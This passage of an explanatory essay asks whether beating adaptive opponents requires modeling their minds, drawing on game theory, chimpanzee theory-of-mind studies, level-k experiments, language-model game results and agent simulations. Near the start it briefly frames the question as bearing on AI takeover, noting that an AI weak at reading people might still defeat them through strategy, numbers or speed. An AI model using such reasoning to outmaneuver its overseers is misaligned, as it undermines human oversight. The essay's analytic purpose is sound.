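# Does outmaneuvering people require modeling their minds?

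## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People, unlike physical obstacles, can respond to what someone plans to do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this difference with the example of kicking a rock or a person down a hill. Someone kicking the rock has to consider its mass, the slope and the likely damage to their foot, none of which depends on what they intend. Someone kicking the person has to hide the plan until it is too late for the person to dodge, and should expect some retaliation.

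The same entry has a harder case. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks give the second a 10% chance of killing him, and cobras give the third a 20% chance. If nobody is on the far bank, he only has to compare these risks, and he takes the safe bridge. But suppose an armed pursuer is there, and she will shoot him if she is waiting at the bridge he picks. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he leans towards the rocks. She can follow that reasoning too, so he leans towards the cobras, but she can also follow that. Any good reason he finds for choosing a bridge is also a reason for her to wait there.

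*Adaptive opposition* consists of opponents who, like the pursuer, observe an agent's moves and change their own in response. The fugitive is doing *recursive modeling*, which means modeling an opponent who is also modeling him. The natural conclusion, that anyone who hopes to beat adaptive opponents has to be good at recursive modeling, can mean at least three things.

### What the claim could mean

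On the strict reading, nobody ever beats responsive people without recursive modeling. One clean counterexample would sink it.

The even-match reading is more cautious. It says that modeling the enemy's mind is necessary when the sides are otherwise equal, but that a side with far more soldiers, money or speed may win without it. A win by a side that did no modeling would be evidence against this reading if the sides were otherwise equal, but not if the winner had a much larger army.

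The modest reading is that modeling people's minds helps in outmaneuvering them but isn't required, and the interesting question is how much it helps. This reading is hard to refute outright, because someone would have to show that modeling is useless or harmful almost everywhere, but it is also the least useful reading for predicting who will win.

Whether the strict reading is true matters for judging which AI systems could be dangerous, and arguments about AI takeover depend in part on it. If it is true, a system that is bad at reading people cannot outmaneuver them, so testing that skill would give useful warning. If it is false, a system could fail every such test and still defeat people through sound strategy, greater numbers or speed.

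### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game that contains the fugitive's problem. Two players, Anna and Ben, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them together. Anna takes Ben's penny if the two match, and Ben takes hers if they differ. Whatever one wins the other loses, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. A player's *best response* is the move with the highest payoff given what that player expects the others to do. If Anna expects heads from Ben, her best response is heads, and if Ben expects heads from Anna, his is tails.

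The *order* of a player's reasoning is the number of layers of beliefs it models. Suppose both players have mostly shown heads so far. At order 0, Anna tracks only behavior. Ben usually shows heads, so she shows heads. At order 1, she models his beliefs. She reasons that Ben has noticed her habit and expects heads again, so he will switch to tails, and she should show tails too. At order 2, she models his beliefs about her beliefs. She reasons that Ben thinks she expects him to switch, so he will stay on heads, and she should show heads too.

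If Anna reasons two orders higher, she returns to the move she started with. An observer who saw only her penny could not tell whether she had thought three layers deep or had just counted how often heads came up. People also do not keep adding layers indefinitely. Premack and Woodruff (1978), the psychologists who introduced the term "theory of mind", remarked that about four steps of embedding (she knows that he doubts that she thinks...) are enough to make humans uncomfortable. Economists use level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to sort players by how many such steps they take.

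In Edgar Allan Poe's *The Purloined Letter*, a schoolboy wins at guessing odd or even, a close relative of this game, by judging how clever his opponent is. A simpleton who has just played even will switch to odd, while a slightly brighter boy will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious, and play even again. According to Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote*, the economist Rubinstein recast the contest as matching pennies, analyzed it with game theory, and found that Poe was wrong.

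The trouble for the schoolboy is an opponent who tosses a coin. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over moves, such as showing heads half the time at random. If Anna shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, her expected winnings per round, in pennies, are

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If $p$ is one half, the first bracket is zero, so the result is zero whatever Ben does and however well he understands her, even if she tells him her strategy. If she shows heads 60% of the time and Ben knows it, he will always show tails and win a fifth of a penny per round from her on average. That figure is her strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much she can lose on average to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response to it.

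When both players toss coins, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, that "counters" itself. One set counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns the most that player can expect against the other players' strategies in the second. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix their moves at random. He also noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, which need not be true in other games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum expected payoff. With more players, or with interests that partly overlap, that guarantee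 can disappear.

The fugitive has such a strategy too. He chooses at random, taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%. His chances of surviving the bridges themselves are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so for each bridge, the chance that he both chooses it and survives its hazards is roughly 0.3. The pursuer can block only one bridge, so he gets across alive about 60% of the time wherever she waits. He has to know about the rocks and the cobras, but he doesn't have to know anything about her, and his odds are the same however many steps ahead she thinks.

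The example already seems to count against the strict reading, but it also shows how modeling can help. If the fugitive had good reason to think the pursuer would wait at the safe bridge, he would take the rocks and survive 90% of the time. Anna gives up a similar advantage by tossing a coin. She breaks even on average, even if Ben shows heads far too often. Whether safe play can also win depends on the game. In poker, unlike matching pennies, an opponent can make many mistakes that lose him money even to a safe player who isn't looking for them.

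### Reading minds and reading behavior

So far "modeling" has meant both counting how often Ben chooses heads and working out what he believes. Only the second involves *theory of mind*. For Premack and Woodruff, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them helps predict what others will do. In contests, it also helps influence what they will do. The broader term *opponent modeling* means estimating how a particular opponent behaves and choosing moves accordingly, whether or not the estimate involves the opponent's beliefs.

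It is notoriously hard to tell from the outside whether someone is modeling another's mind or only predicting behavior, and the longest argument about this concerns chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man failing to reach some bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. They proposed that she understood what the man wanted. But they acknowledged that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events without considering his purposes, and that this first experiment could not settle which explanation was right.

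Later experiments used competition, which is closer to the present question. In one design, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room with hidden food in it. The low-ranking animal went for the food more readily when the dominant had not seen where it was put. That looks like reasoning about what a rival knows. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, answered that a rule about behavior would explain the result equally well: a dominant who was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and one who was absent probably won't. Their objection applies generally, because any inference to "he saw it" has to start from some visible cue, such as which way he was facing, and an animal that has the cue can predict the behavior without the inference. Adding more control conditions of the same kind therefore can't show whether the animal makes the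 inference.

Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, replied that rules of this sort predict behavior only in familiar or very similar situations, whereas an animal that understands what a rival is after can cope with new ones. In one experiment they cited, chimpanzees could steal food from a person who had lowered her head and could not see them, by reaching through either a noisy door or a silent one. The chimpanzees preferred the silent door from the first trials. A skeptic can invent a separate rule to explain this result and each of the dozens of others, but Call and Tomasello saw no independent evidence for any of these rules, and noted that the same skepticism would also deny such understanding to human infants. They conceded that there was no evidence at the time that chimpanzees understood *false* beliefs, which a bluff exploits.

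Povinelli and Vonk had also described a test that could change their minds. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in the dark and a blue one she can see through, and the question is whether she then begs from the person wearing the blue one. She has never seen anyone behave with such a bucket on, so she has no rule about behavior to rely on. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reported a test built on this idea. Apes learned at close range that a cloth barrier was either opaque or see-through, then watched a film in which a man hid behind an identical-looking barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. The apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the place where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. The others showed no such preference. The evidence is suggestive but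 rather thin, because the comparison rested on 30 animals, the difference was modest (p = 0.033), and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* found no sign that dogs draw on their own experience in this way. Psychologists are still arguing about children. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, from 2026, defends the view that four-year-olds attribute beliefs, against a critic who thinks they use a simpler rule, that people who can see everything act successfully and people who can't will fail.

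In contests, modeling an opponent's mind differs in practice from tracking their behavior when the opponent does something new. Past behavior is a good guide until opponents change their habits, and adaptive opponents do so on purpose. Cuzzolin (2026) makes a similar case for machines in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, arguing that pattern-matching cannot explain why people act as they do and that only theory of mind has the potential to handle rare situations. But Cuzzolin admits that a theory of other minds must also come from observation unless it is built in from the start, and that how it then reaches beyond what anyone has observed is an open question.

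### Other ways to win, and what would count as evidence

Coin-tossing is one alternative to modeling: a strategy that nobody can exploit. Another is a rule that controls the opponent's incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of armies that shoot deserters. Once running away is at least as dangerous as fighting, each soldier has reason to stay, and the commander need not follow any individual soldier's thoughts. (Whoever made the rule did have to assume that soldiers would rather live, which is a thin sort of model, but still a model.)

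A player with superior resources can also win without modeling the opponent's mind. Suppose Anna has 90 pennies and Ben has 10, both toss coins, and they play until one of them is broke. Each round is fair, but Anna ends up with everything 90% of the time. Or suppose Anna is quick enough to see Ben's penny before she sets down her own. Then she wins every round, however insightful Ben is, unless he finds a way to hide his penny.

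These are toy cases. The most direct test of the claim in real contests would be a win over capable people by a system shown not to model its opponents. Showing this is hard, because the chimpanzee dispute suggests that clever-looking behavior reveals little about what produces it. It is easier with computer programs than with apes, because researchers can inspect what information a program takes in and what it computes. But they still have to distinguish the program from its designers. A fixed strategy may contain no model of anyone and still succeed because its designers thought hard about how people play.

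The other useful kind of evidence is a change in the outcome when someone adds or removes modeling and keeps everything else the same. Cuzzolin cites one such result, from a simulated environment in which agents succeed more often when they gain theory of mind. By itself, this supports only the modest reading, since a skill can help an agent without being necessary. Wars and conquests can't be tested this way. Commanders on both sides usually think about each other, nobody can rerun the campaign with one of them thinking less, and when the shrewder side wins, it may have won because it had more guns.

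## The number-guessing game

In matching pennies, players choose heads or tails however deeply they reason, so an observer cannot tell from the choice how deeply they thought. Economists who want to measure depth of reasoning often use another game. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other choices, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Each further step of reasoning normally leads to a lower number, so a player's number suggests how many steps they took.

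Economists call this game a beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. To win, a reader has to work out what readers on average expect the average opinion to be, and Keynes believed that some people reasoned several steps further.

### Levels of reasoning

In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the others at all and picks a number at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and best responds with two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-$k$ player guesses

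$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k.$$

(This ignores the small effect that a player's own number has on the average.) A player's level is one higher than her order of modeling, as defined for matching pennies. A level-1 player predicts only behavior, which is order 0. Players first attribute beliefs at level 2, where they think the others expect random guesses.

The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If any players chose positive numbers, two-thirds of the average would be lower than the highest guess, so whoever made that guess could improve their chances by going lower. If everyone picks 0, nobody has a reason to change their guess.

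Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, dropped the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level down. In their model the share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Players at level $k$ don't realize that anyone thinks as far as they do, but they know the relative numbers of everyone below them. They therefore believe that the share of level-$h$ players, for each $h$ below $k$, is

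$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}.$$

Suppose the average is 1.5 steps. Then 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with the rest higher. A level-1 player still guesses 33.3. A level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player believes that 28% are at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2, so she expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

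These guesses are higher than the level-k ones (22.2 and 14.8) because cognitive-hierarchy players always account for people who choose at random, who pull the average up. The gap widens with depth. Level-k guesses keep falling toward 0, but if players average 1.5 steps of thinking, cognitive-hierarchy guesses never fall below about 22.3. Players who think many steps ahead already account for nearly everybody correctly, so another step hardly changes their forecast. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in one formula, with a parameter that sets how much weight a player gives to levels further below her. At one extreme she considers only the level just below her, as in level-k, and at the other she considers all the lower levels in their true proportions.

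Camerer and colleagues found that the level-k assumption fitted their data about as well as the one in their cognitive hierarchy model. They preferred their own model partly because its players' beliefs about the crowd become more accurate as they think further, whereas a high-level player in level-k is very wrong about the crowd.

### How far people think

In the classic experiment, reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran four sessions of the two-thirds game with 67 students in all. In each session, 15 to 18 students sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13. After every round, Nagel wrote all the chosen numbers and their average on the blackboard.

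In the first round the average was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Close to half of the guesses fell near 33 or 22, the level-1 and level-2 numbers, with few in between, and at most a tenth of the players went to level 3 or beyond. About 10% chose numbers above 67, which can't be the target even if everybody picks 100. The best choice would have been about 25, and roughly a quarter of the students were near it. Nagel also ran sessions with other multipliers. The average fell to 27 when the target was half the average and rose to 60 when it was four-thirds of the average, which shows that many players were responding to the rules and not choosing at random.

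Over the four rounds, the median guess fell from around 30 to between 3 and 10, depending on the session. When Nagel measured the students' later guesses from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, which suggests that they weren't thinking more deeply. She found that a simpler rule explained the changes better. Players who had aimed too high aimed lower next time, relative to the last average, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the adjustments she examined fitted this rule. Players can follow it without a theory of what anyone else believes, and it still took the group most of the way to equilibrium.

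Later estimates of human depth mostly lie between one and two steps. Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median of 1.61 steps. Values between 1 and 2 also explained the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. But groups differed widely. Chief executives guessed 37.9 on average, which corresponds to about 1.0 step, and the estimate for a group of 80-year-olds was 1.1, about the same as for Nagel's students. The estimates were 2.8 steps for portfolio managers, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology, and 3.7 for game theorists.

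Such figures depend heavily on the method. Camerer and colleagues chose the number of steps that best reproduced the average guess. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted the individual guesses instead. For people playing the two-thirds game, they estimated 0.00 steps, with a confidence interval reaching up to 1.09. Some of the students may still have been reasoning, because the guesses are scattered and shallow reasoning is hard to distinguish from noise with a single-parameter model.

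The starting point of 50 is an assumption too. Burchardi and Penczynski tested it by having teammates send each other a proposed number with reasons. From these messages, the researchers could read what players thought a naive player would do. They classed about a fifth of the players as non-strategic. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) repeated the experiment more than a decade later and found the same pattern of beliefs about naive players, although the new players themselves chose lower numbers.

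### Thinking too far

Suppose Anna joins a game with ten other people. Four of them guess 50, four guess 33 and two guess 22. Anna has worked out the equilibrium and guesses 0. The eleven guesses average 34.2, so the target is 22.8, and the two players at 22 share the prize. Even the players at 33 are closer than Anna. If she had stopped at level 3 and guessed 15, the target would have been 23.7 and she would still have lost. If she had guessed 24, the target would have been 24.2 and she would have won outright.

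So Anna can reason flawlessly and still lose to people who took only two steps of reasoning. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin breaks even on average against anybody, but in a group of eleven, picking 0 wins only if the others also pick numbers close to 0. To win, Anna has to judge how far toward 0 the others will go, and go slightly further.

This supports the idea that beating people requires a model of them, but it doesn't show that the model has to include their beliefs. Anna needs a good forecast of the average. She could get one by reasoning about what the others think, or she could learn from Nagel's results that groups of students tend to average about 37. She can then do well against a new class of students by guessing two-thirds of that, without considering what they believe.

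With only two players, Anna needs no forecast either. If the lower number is $a$ and the higher is $b$, their average is $(a+b)/2$ and the target is two-thirds of that, $(a+b)/3$. The average is the midpoint between the two numbers and the target is below it, so the lower number always wins. Zero can therefore tie but never lose, which makes it a *weakly dominant strategy*, meaning that it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. With a third player, Anna needs a forecast again. If the other two choose 10 and 80, a guess of 26 wins and a guess of 0 loses.

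People are bad at spotting this. In an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, only 10% of students and 37% of people attending conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose 0 in the two-player game. Most of these players had failed to understand the game. The obstacle can't have been a poor model of the opponent, since they didn't need to model the opponent to choose correctly.

### Do people have a fixed level?

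If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, like height, players' depth in one game would predict who would outwit whom in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this by having the same people play two families of games. People's estimated levels of reasoning in one family did not correlate with their levels in the other, and how two players ranked in the first did not help predict how they ranked in the second. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's levels either. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

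The main reply is that how deeply people reason is partly a choice. In the economists Alaoui and Penta's models of *endogenous depth of reasoning*, a person takes another step only if the expected gain is worth the mental effort. She may also stop early because she thinks her opponents will. A level-1 move then shows where someone stopped in that game, against those people, but is weak evidence of how far she could have gone. On this view, levels shift between games because the effort and rewards differ.

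Some evidence supports this. Camerer and colleagues estimated that raising the prize from $1 to $4 per person per round at least doubled the number of steps of reasoning people took in one version of the guessing game. They also found more steps among people with unusual analytical skill or training, who presumably find thinking easier. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked 394 students to choose complete plans for a repeated dilemma and to say what plans they expected from others. Students who did better on a test of logical puzzles were more likely to reason at level 2 rather than level 1, as were students with more experience of the game.

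If any level of reasoning can be explained by the effort and reward of thinking, the theory can explain every result afterwards but predicts very little. Researchers can test it only by deliberately changing the effort or the reward, as they did in the experiment with larger prizes.

People also differ in whether they adjust to their opponents, which matters more in Anna's game than depth of reasoning. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which people with high scores on cognitive tests adjusted better to their opponents' ability, while people below a certain threshold did not adjust to it.

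### Language models in the same games

Alekseenko and colleagues then gave the game to five language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025). They copied 16 set-ups from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model for each set-up. In the instructions, they described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as them. Three of the set-ups used 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average. If the opponents had behaved like the people in the original experiments, the winning number would have been close to two-thirds of the human average.

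| Opponents in the instructions | Human average | Two-thirds of it | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

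The models mostly guessed lower than people had, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated play, but a lower guess was not always closer to the winning number. Against the students of various subjects, the two GPT-4o models were on average close to the winning number, while Llama 4 Maverick was far too low. It was also much too low against the game theorists, who did not play as theory recommends either. Claude Sonnet 4 was the closest of the five in the other two cases. All five models lowered their guesses when the instructions described more sophisticated opponents, so they were using the information, though not always well.

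In the two-player game, none of the 500 answers explained that 0 can never lose. Against an opponent described as a first-year economics student, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against a conference audience and 18.7 against the student, so describing a weaker opponent led it to give up an unbeatable move. The instruction to share the students' education may have encouraged this, but paying attention to the opponent still made its play worse.

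Models trained to work through problems in steps before answering did better. Kader and Lee compared three such "reasoning" models (o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, from 2025) with the older GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model answered 100 times. In an eleven-player game with a target of two-thirds, Kader and Lee estimated 4.4 steps for o1-preview and 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, against 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.4 for GPT-4 and 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With two players, o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would, so even in 2024 not all language models failed the two-player game.

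The high scores fell when Kader and Lee changed the target to four-thirds of the average, so that reasoning should push guesses up towards 100. The estimate for o1-preview dropped to about one step and the estimates for the other five models dropped to zero, even though all six had correctly answered questions about the rules. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had learned from many published discussions in which the numbers go down.

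The models also played the money-request game. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the natural level-0 choice, 19 is the best response to 20, 18 is the best response to 19, and so on. People mostly play at levels 2 and 3. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched or exceeded them, but no other model got much beyond level 1, not even o1-preview, which had reached the highest level in the guessing game. The models' levels shifted between games much as people's had.

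Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers a stronger interpretation, that a language model retrieves a level associated with the type of game and that the model's size sets the level. Teo tested six sizes of one 2024 model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, larger models generally chose lower numbers up to 14 billion parameters, apart from an irregular result at 3 billion. The largest model broke this pattern by answering 44.4 (100 × 2/3 × 2/3) at every setting. Each model also kept to one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses were spread over several levels.

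The claim that the levels are static rests on a different game, in which four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pot. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. This is decent evidence about these models, which are old and fairly small. Teo acknowledges that larger models elsewhere change their behavior in the last round, when their choices can no longer affect later rounds.

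A model can also rely too much on theory. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, also from 2026, used a two-player version in which a player's score depends on the distance from the target, so the lower number no longer always does best. In one of its sample games, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose 0 because a rational opponent would exploit anything higher. If the other player picks 50, a guess of 0 misses the target by 16.7, while a guess of 25 hits it exactly.

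Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They altered three known games and built a new one to make published answers harder to recall. They also made sure that different depths of reasoning led to different moves. They then separated two skills that the ordinary guessing game mixes.

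One skill is working out the right move once the opponent's level is known. Given a description of that level, the three models other than Claude chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, even when this took up to ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54% of trials, mostly because it stopped one step short.

The other skill is working out the opponent's level. Here the models were given 30 of the opponent's past moves and no description. They still chose correctly in 80% to 91% of trials in an altered money-request game, but in only 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. Against an opponent who wasn't reasoning, they tended to make Anna's mistake. They identified the opponent correctly in their written reasoning but then reasoned several steps too far.

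Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40% of trials with such a remark and 19% of trials without one. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the rates were 21% and 10%. These gaps don't establish that modeling minds helps, because nobody switched the modeling on or off, and the remarks may simply have been more common in easier trials. The model that made such remarks more often was also slightly less successful overall. DeepSeek made them in 66% of trials and Claude in 6%, yet the figures imply that DeepSeek was right in about 18% of all trials and Claude in about 21%.

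## Hide-and-seek against opponents that model you back

In the number-guessing game, most people reasoned one or two steps ahead about a crowd. In repeated hide-and-seek, two players face each other for many rounds, so each can learn from the other's past moves. The game has the same structure as matching pennies. Ben hides behind a wall or a tree, and Anna searches one of the two. She wins the round if she finds him, and otherwise he wins. A player who chooses at random wins about half the rounds here too, so the interesting matches are between players who try to predict each other.

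Researchers have to infer the order of modeling in people and chimpanzees from their behavior. For hide-and-seek, they can write programs that play at a known order and test them against each other, people or language models.

### Players of order 0, 1 and 2

The orders work as they did with the pennies. If each player remembers only the last round, an order-0 Ben expects Anna to search the same place again, so he hides in the other one. An order-1 Anna expects him to do this, so she searches a different place each round. An order-2 Ben expects her to take him for an order-0 player and switch, so he hides in the place she has just searched.

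Suppose that in the first round, with no history to go on, Anna searches the wall and Ben hides at the tree. The table shows five rounds of an order-1 Anna playing against each version of Ben.

| Round | Anna searches | Order-0 Ben hides at | Winner | Order-2 Ben hides at | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | tree | Ben | tree | Ben |
| 2 | tree | tree | Anna | wall | Ben |
| 3 | wall | wall | Anna | tree | Ben |
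| 4 | tree | tree | Anna | wall | Ben |
| 5 | wall | wall | Anna | tree | Ben |

Anna's searches are identical in the two matches because she bases them only on her own past moves. After the first round, she finds the order-0 Ben every time but never finds the order-2 Ben, because in that match she is wrong about what kind of opponent she is playing.

The order-2 Ben ends up following a simple rule of hiding where Anna has just searched. He could have reached the same rule by noticing that she always switches, without attributing any beliefs to her, which is the same problem that arose with the chimpanzees.

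A sensible Anna would also notice that she keeps losing. The players that researchers program do this by keeping several predictions at once. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, gave each player one prediction for every order up to its own, and a level of confidence in each order above 0. Applied to hide-and-seek, an order-1 player whose order-1 reasoning points to the wall would estimate the chance that the opponent is there as

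$$P(\text{wall}) = (1-c)\,b + c,$$

where $b$ is the probability suggested by the opponent's past hiding places and $c$ is the player's confidence in its order-1 reasoning. If $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.65, so the player searches the wall. Afterwards it adjusts its confidence. With a learning speed of 0.6, confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if the order-1 prediction was right and falls to 0.2 if it was wrong. A player whose deeper predictions keep failing ends up playing like a shallower one.

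Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, built players that do something similar with probability theory. Their order-0 player keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the log-odds that the opponent will choose the tree, and after each round it updates the estimate to

$$\mu + \Sigma\,\bigl(a - s(\mu)\bigr).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the opponent chose the tree and 0 if not, $s(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$ turns the log-odds $\mu$ into a probability, and $\Sigma$ measures the player's uncertainty. The estimate changes more when the opponent's choice is more surprising or the player is less certain. If $\mu$ is 0 (a 50% chance) and $\Sigma$ is 1, seeing the opponent choose the tree once raises $\mu$ to 0.5, a probability of about 62%.

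The order-1 player works out what an order-0 opponent would now estimate from the order-1 player's past moves. It also has to estimate, from the opponent's play, how fast the opponent learns and how erratically the opponent chooses. The order-2 player also doesn't know whether its opponent is order 0 or order 1, so it considers both and gives more weight to whichever has better predicted the opponent's moves. Higher-order players do the same, each assuming that its opponent is of a lower order.

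### What each added order is worth

These programs can be identical except for their order, so matches between them can isolate its effect in a way that wars cannot. De Weerd and colleagues ran such matches in four zero-sum games: rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game. They varied how fast each player learned and averaged the results over many matches.

In rock-paper-scissors, order-1 players beat order-0 players as long as they learned at least modestly fast, and they won almost every round when both learned fast. Order-2 players had nearly as large an advantage over order-1 players. But order-3 players beat order-2 players only narrowly, and order-4 players had no advantage over order-3 players. At that point the faster learner usually won, however many layers either player modeled.

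The pattern was much the same in a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other, so it does not seem to arise only because a deep player runs out of distinct predictions when there are three moves. It also held in the bidding game, where each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, uses each once, and wins a round by playing the higher token. On a scale from −1 to 1, order 2's advantage over order 1 was on average 0.13 smaller than order 1's over order 0. Order 3 scored above 0.1 against order 2 only when the order-2 player did not learn at all.

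De Weerd and colleagues traced the drop to how the order-2 player reacts when its predictions fail. Both players start at order 0 and climb as their deeper predictions come true. Once the order-3 player is playing at order 2, all of the order-2 player's predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and drops back to order 0. When the order-3 player tries to exploit that, the order-2 player recognizes the new pattern and climbs again. These frequent changes protect the order-2 player because the deeper player struggles to keep up with them.

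Predictability also mattered in the fourth game, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock. Every move loses to two others, so a player who knows what the opponent expects still can't be sure how the opponent will reply. Modeling helped less in this game, and an order-2 player that learned slowly even lost to an order-1 player.

In simple games like rock-paper-scissors, De Weerd and colleagues also found that a player seemed to gain more from remembering more of the opponent's past moves than from modeling the opponent's beliefs. In the bidding game, which requires planning over several rounds, modeling helped in ways that memory did not. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), they studied trading, where interests partly overlap, and again found diminishing returns beyond second-order theory of mind.

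These results may not explain why people rarely go deeper than two steps, because Devaine and colleagues got different ones. They paired players of orders 0 to 4 in every combination, repeated each match 500 times and compared earnings after 512 rounds. In hide-and-seek the deeper player always came out ahead, even at order 4 against order 3. The gain was smaller when the players were far apart in depth, because a deep player has more possible opponents to tell apart. The two sets of results probably differ because Devaine's players estimate how fast an opponent learns, while De Weerd's assume that she learns as fast as they do. Match length is a less likely reason, since De Weerd and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors matches of 100 games and saw no real change.

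Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution by letting players with higher scores become more common. In a population that only played hide-and-seek, order 0 died out first, then order 1, and so on until only order 4 was left. They also used a cooperative game, the battle of the sexes, in which two players do best by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. In this game it helps to have a partner who can predict you, so a shallow player loses little by meeting a deeper one. Once cooperation was common enough and the games were long enough, the population settled into a mixture of orders 1 and 2. Adding players who followed the equilibrium strategy or repeated choices that had been rewarded before made little difference, except in short games.

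On this account, cooperation rather than contests could have led evolution to cap human depth near order 2, even if deeper thinking took no extra effort. This is speculative as history because it assumes that people inherit a fixed depth and that two small games can stand in for social life. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, also found that limited reasoning can evolve, but in a different game and with players who sometimes reason incorrectly.

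The simulations support the even-match reading in a narrow setting. Between programs that are otherwise alike, one more layer of modeling often decides who wins, at least up to order 2. The simulations don't support the strict reading, because order-0 players win too, for example against an opponent that never learns.

### People against artificial modelers

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play against the same kind of programs. The 26 participants in the analysis each faced programs of order 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth that ignored the participant's choices and chose at random, picking one option with 65% probability. Each match lasted 60 rounds, and participants had 1.3 seconds for each choice.

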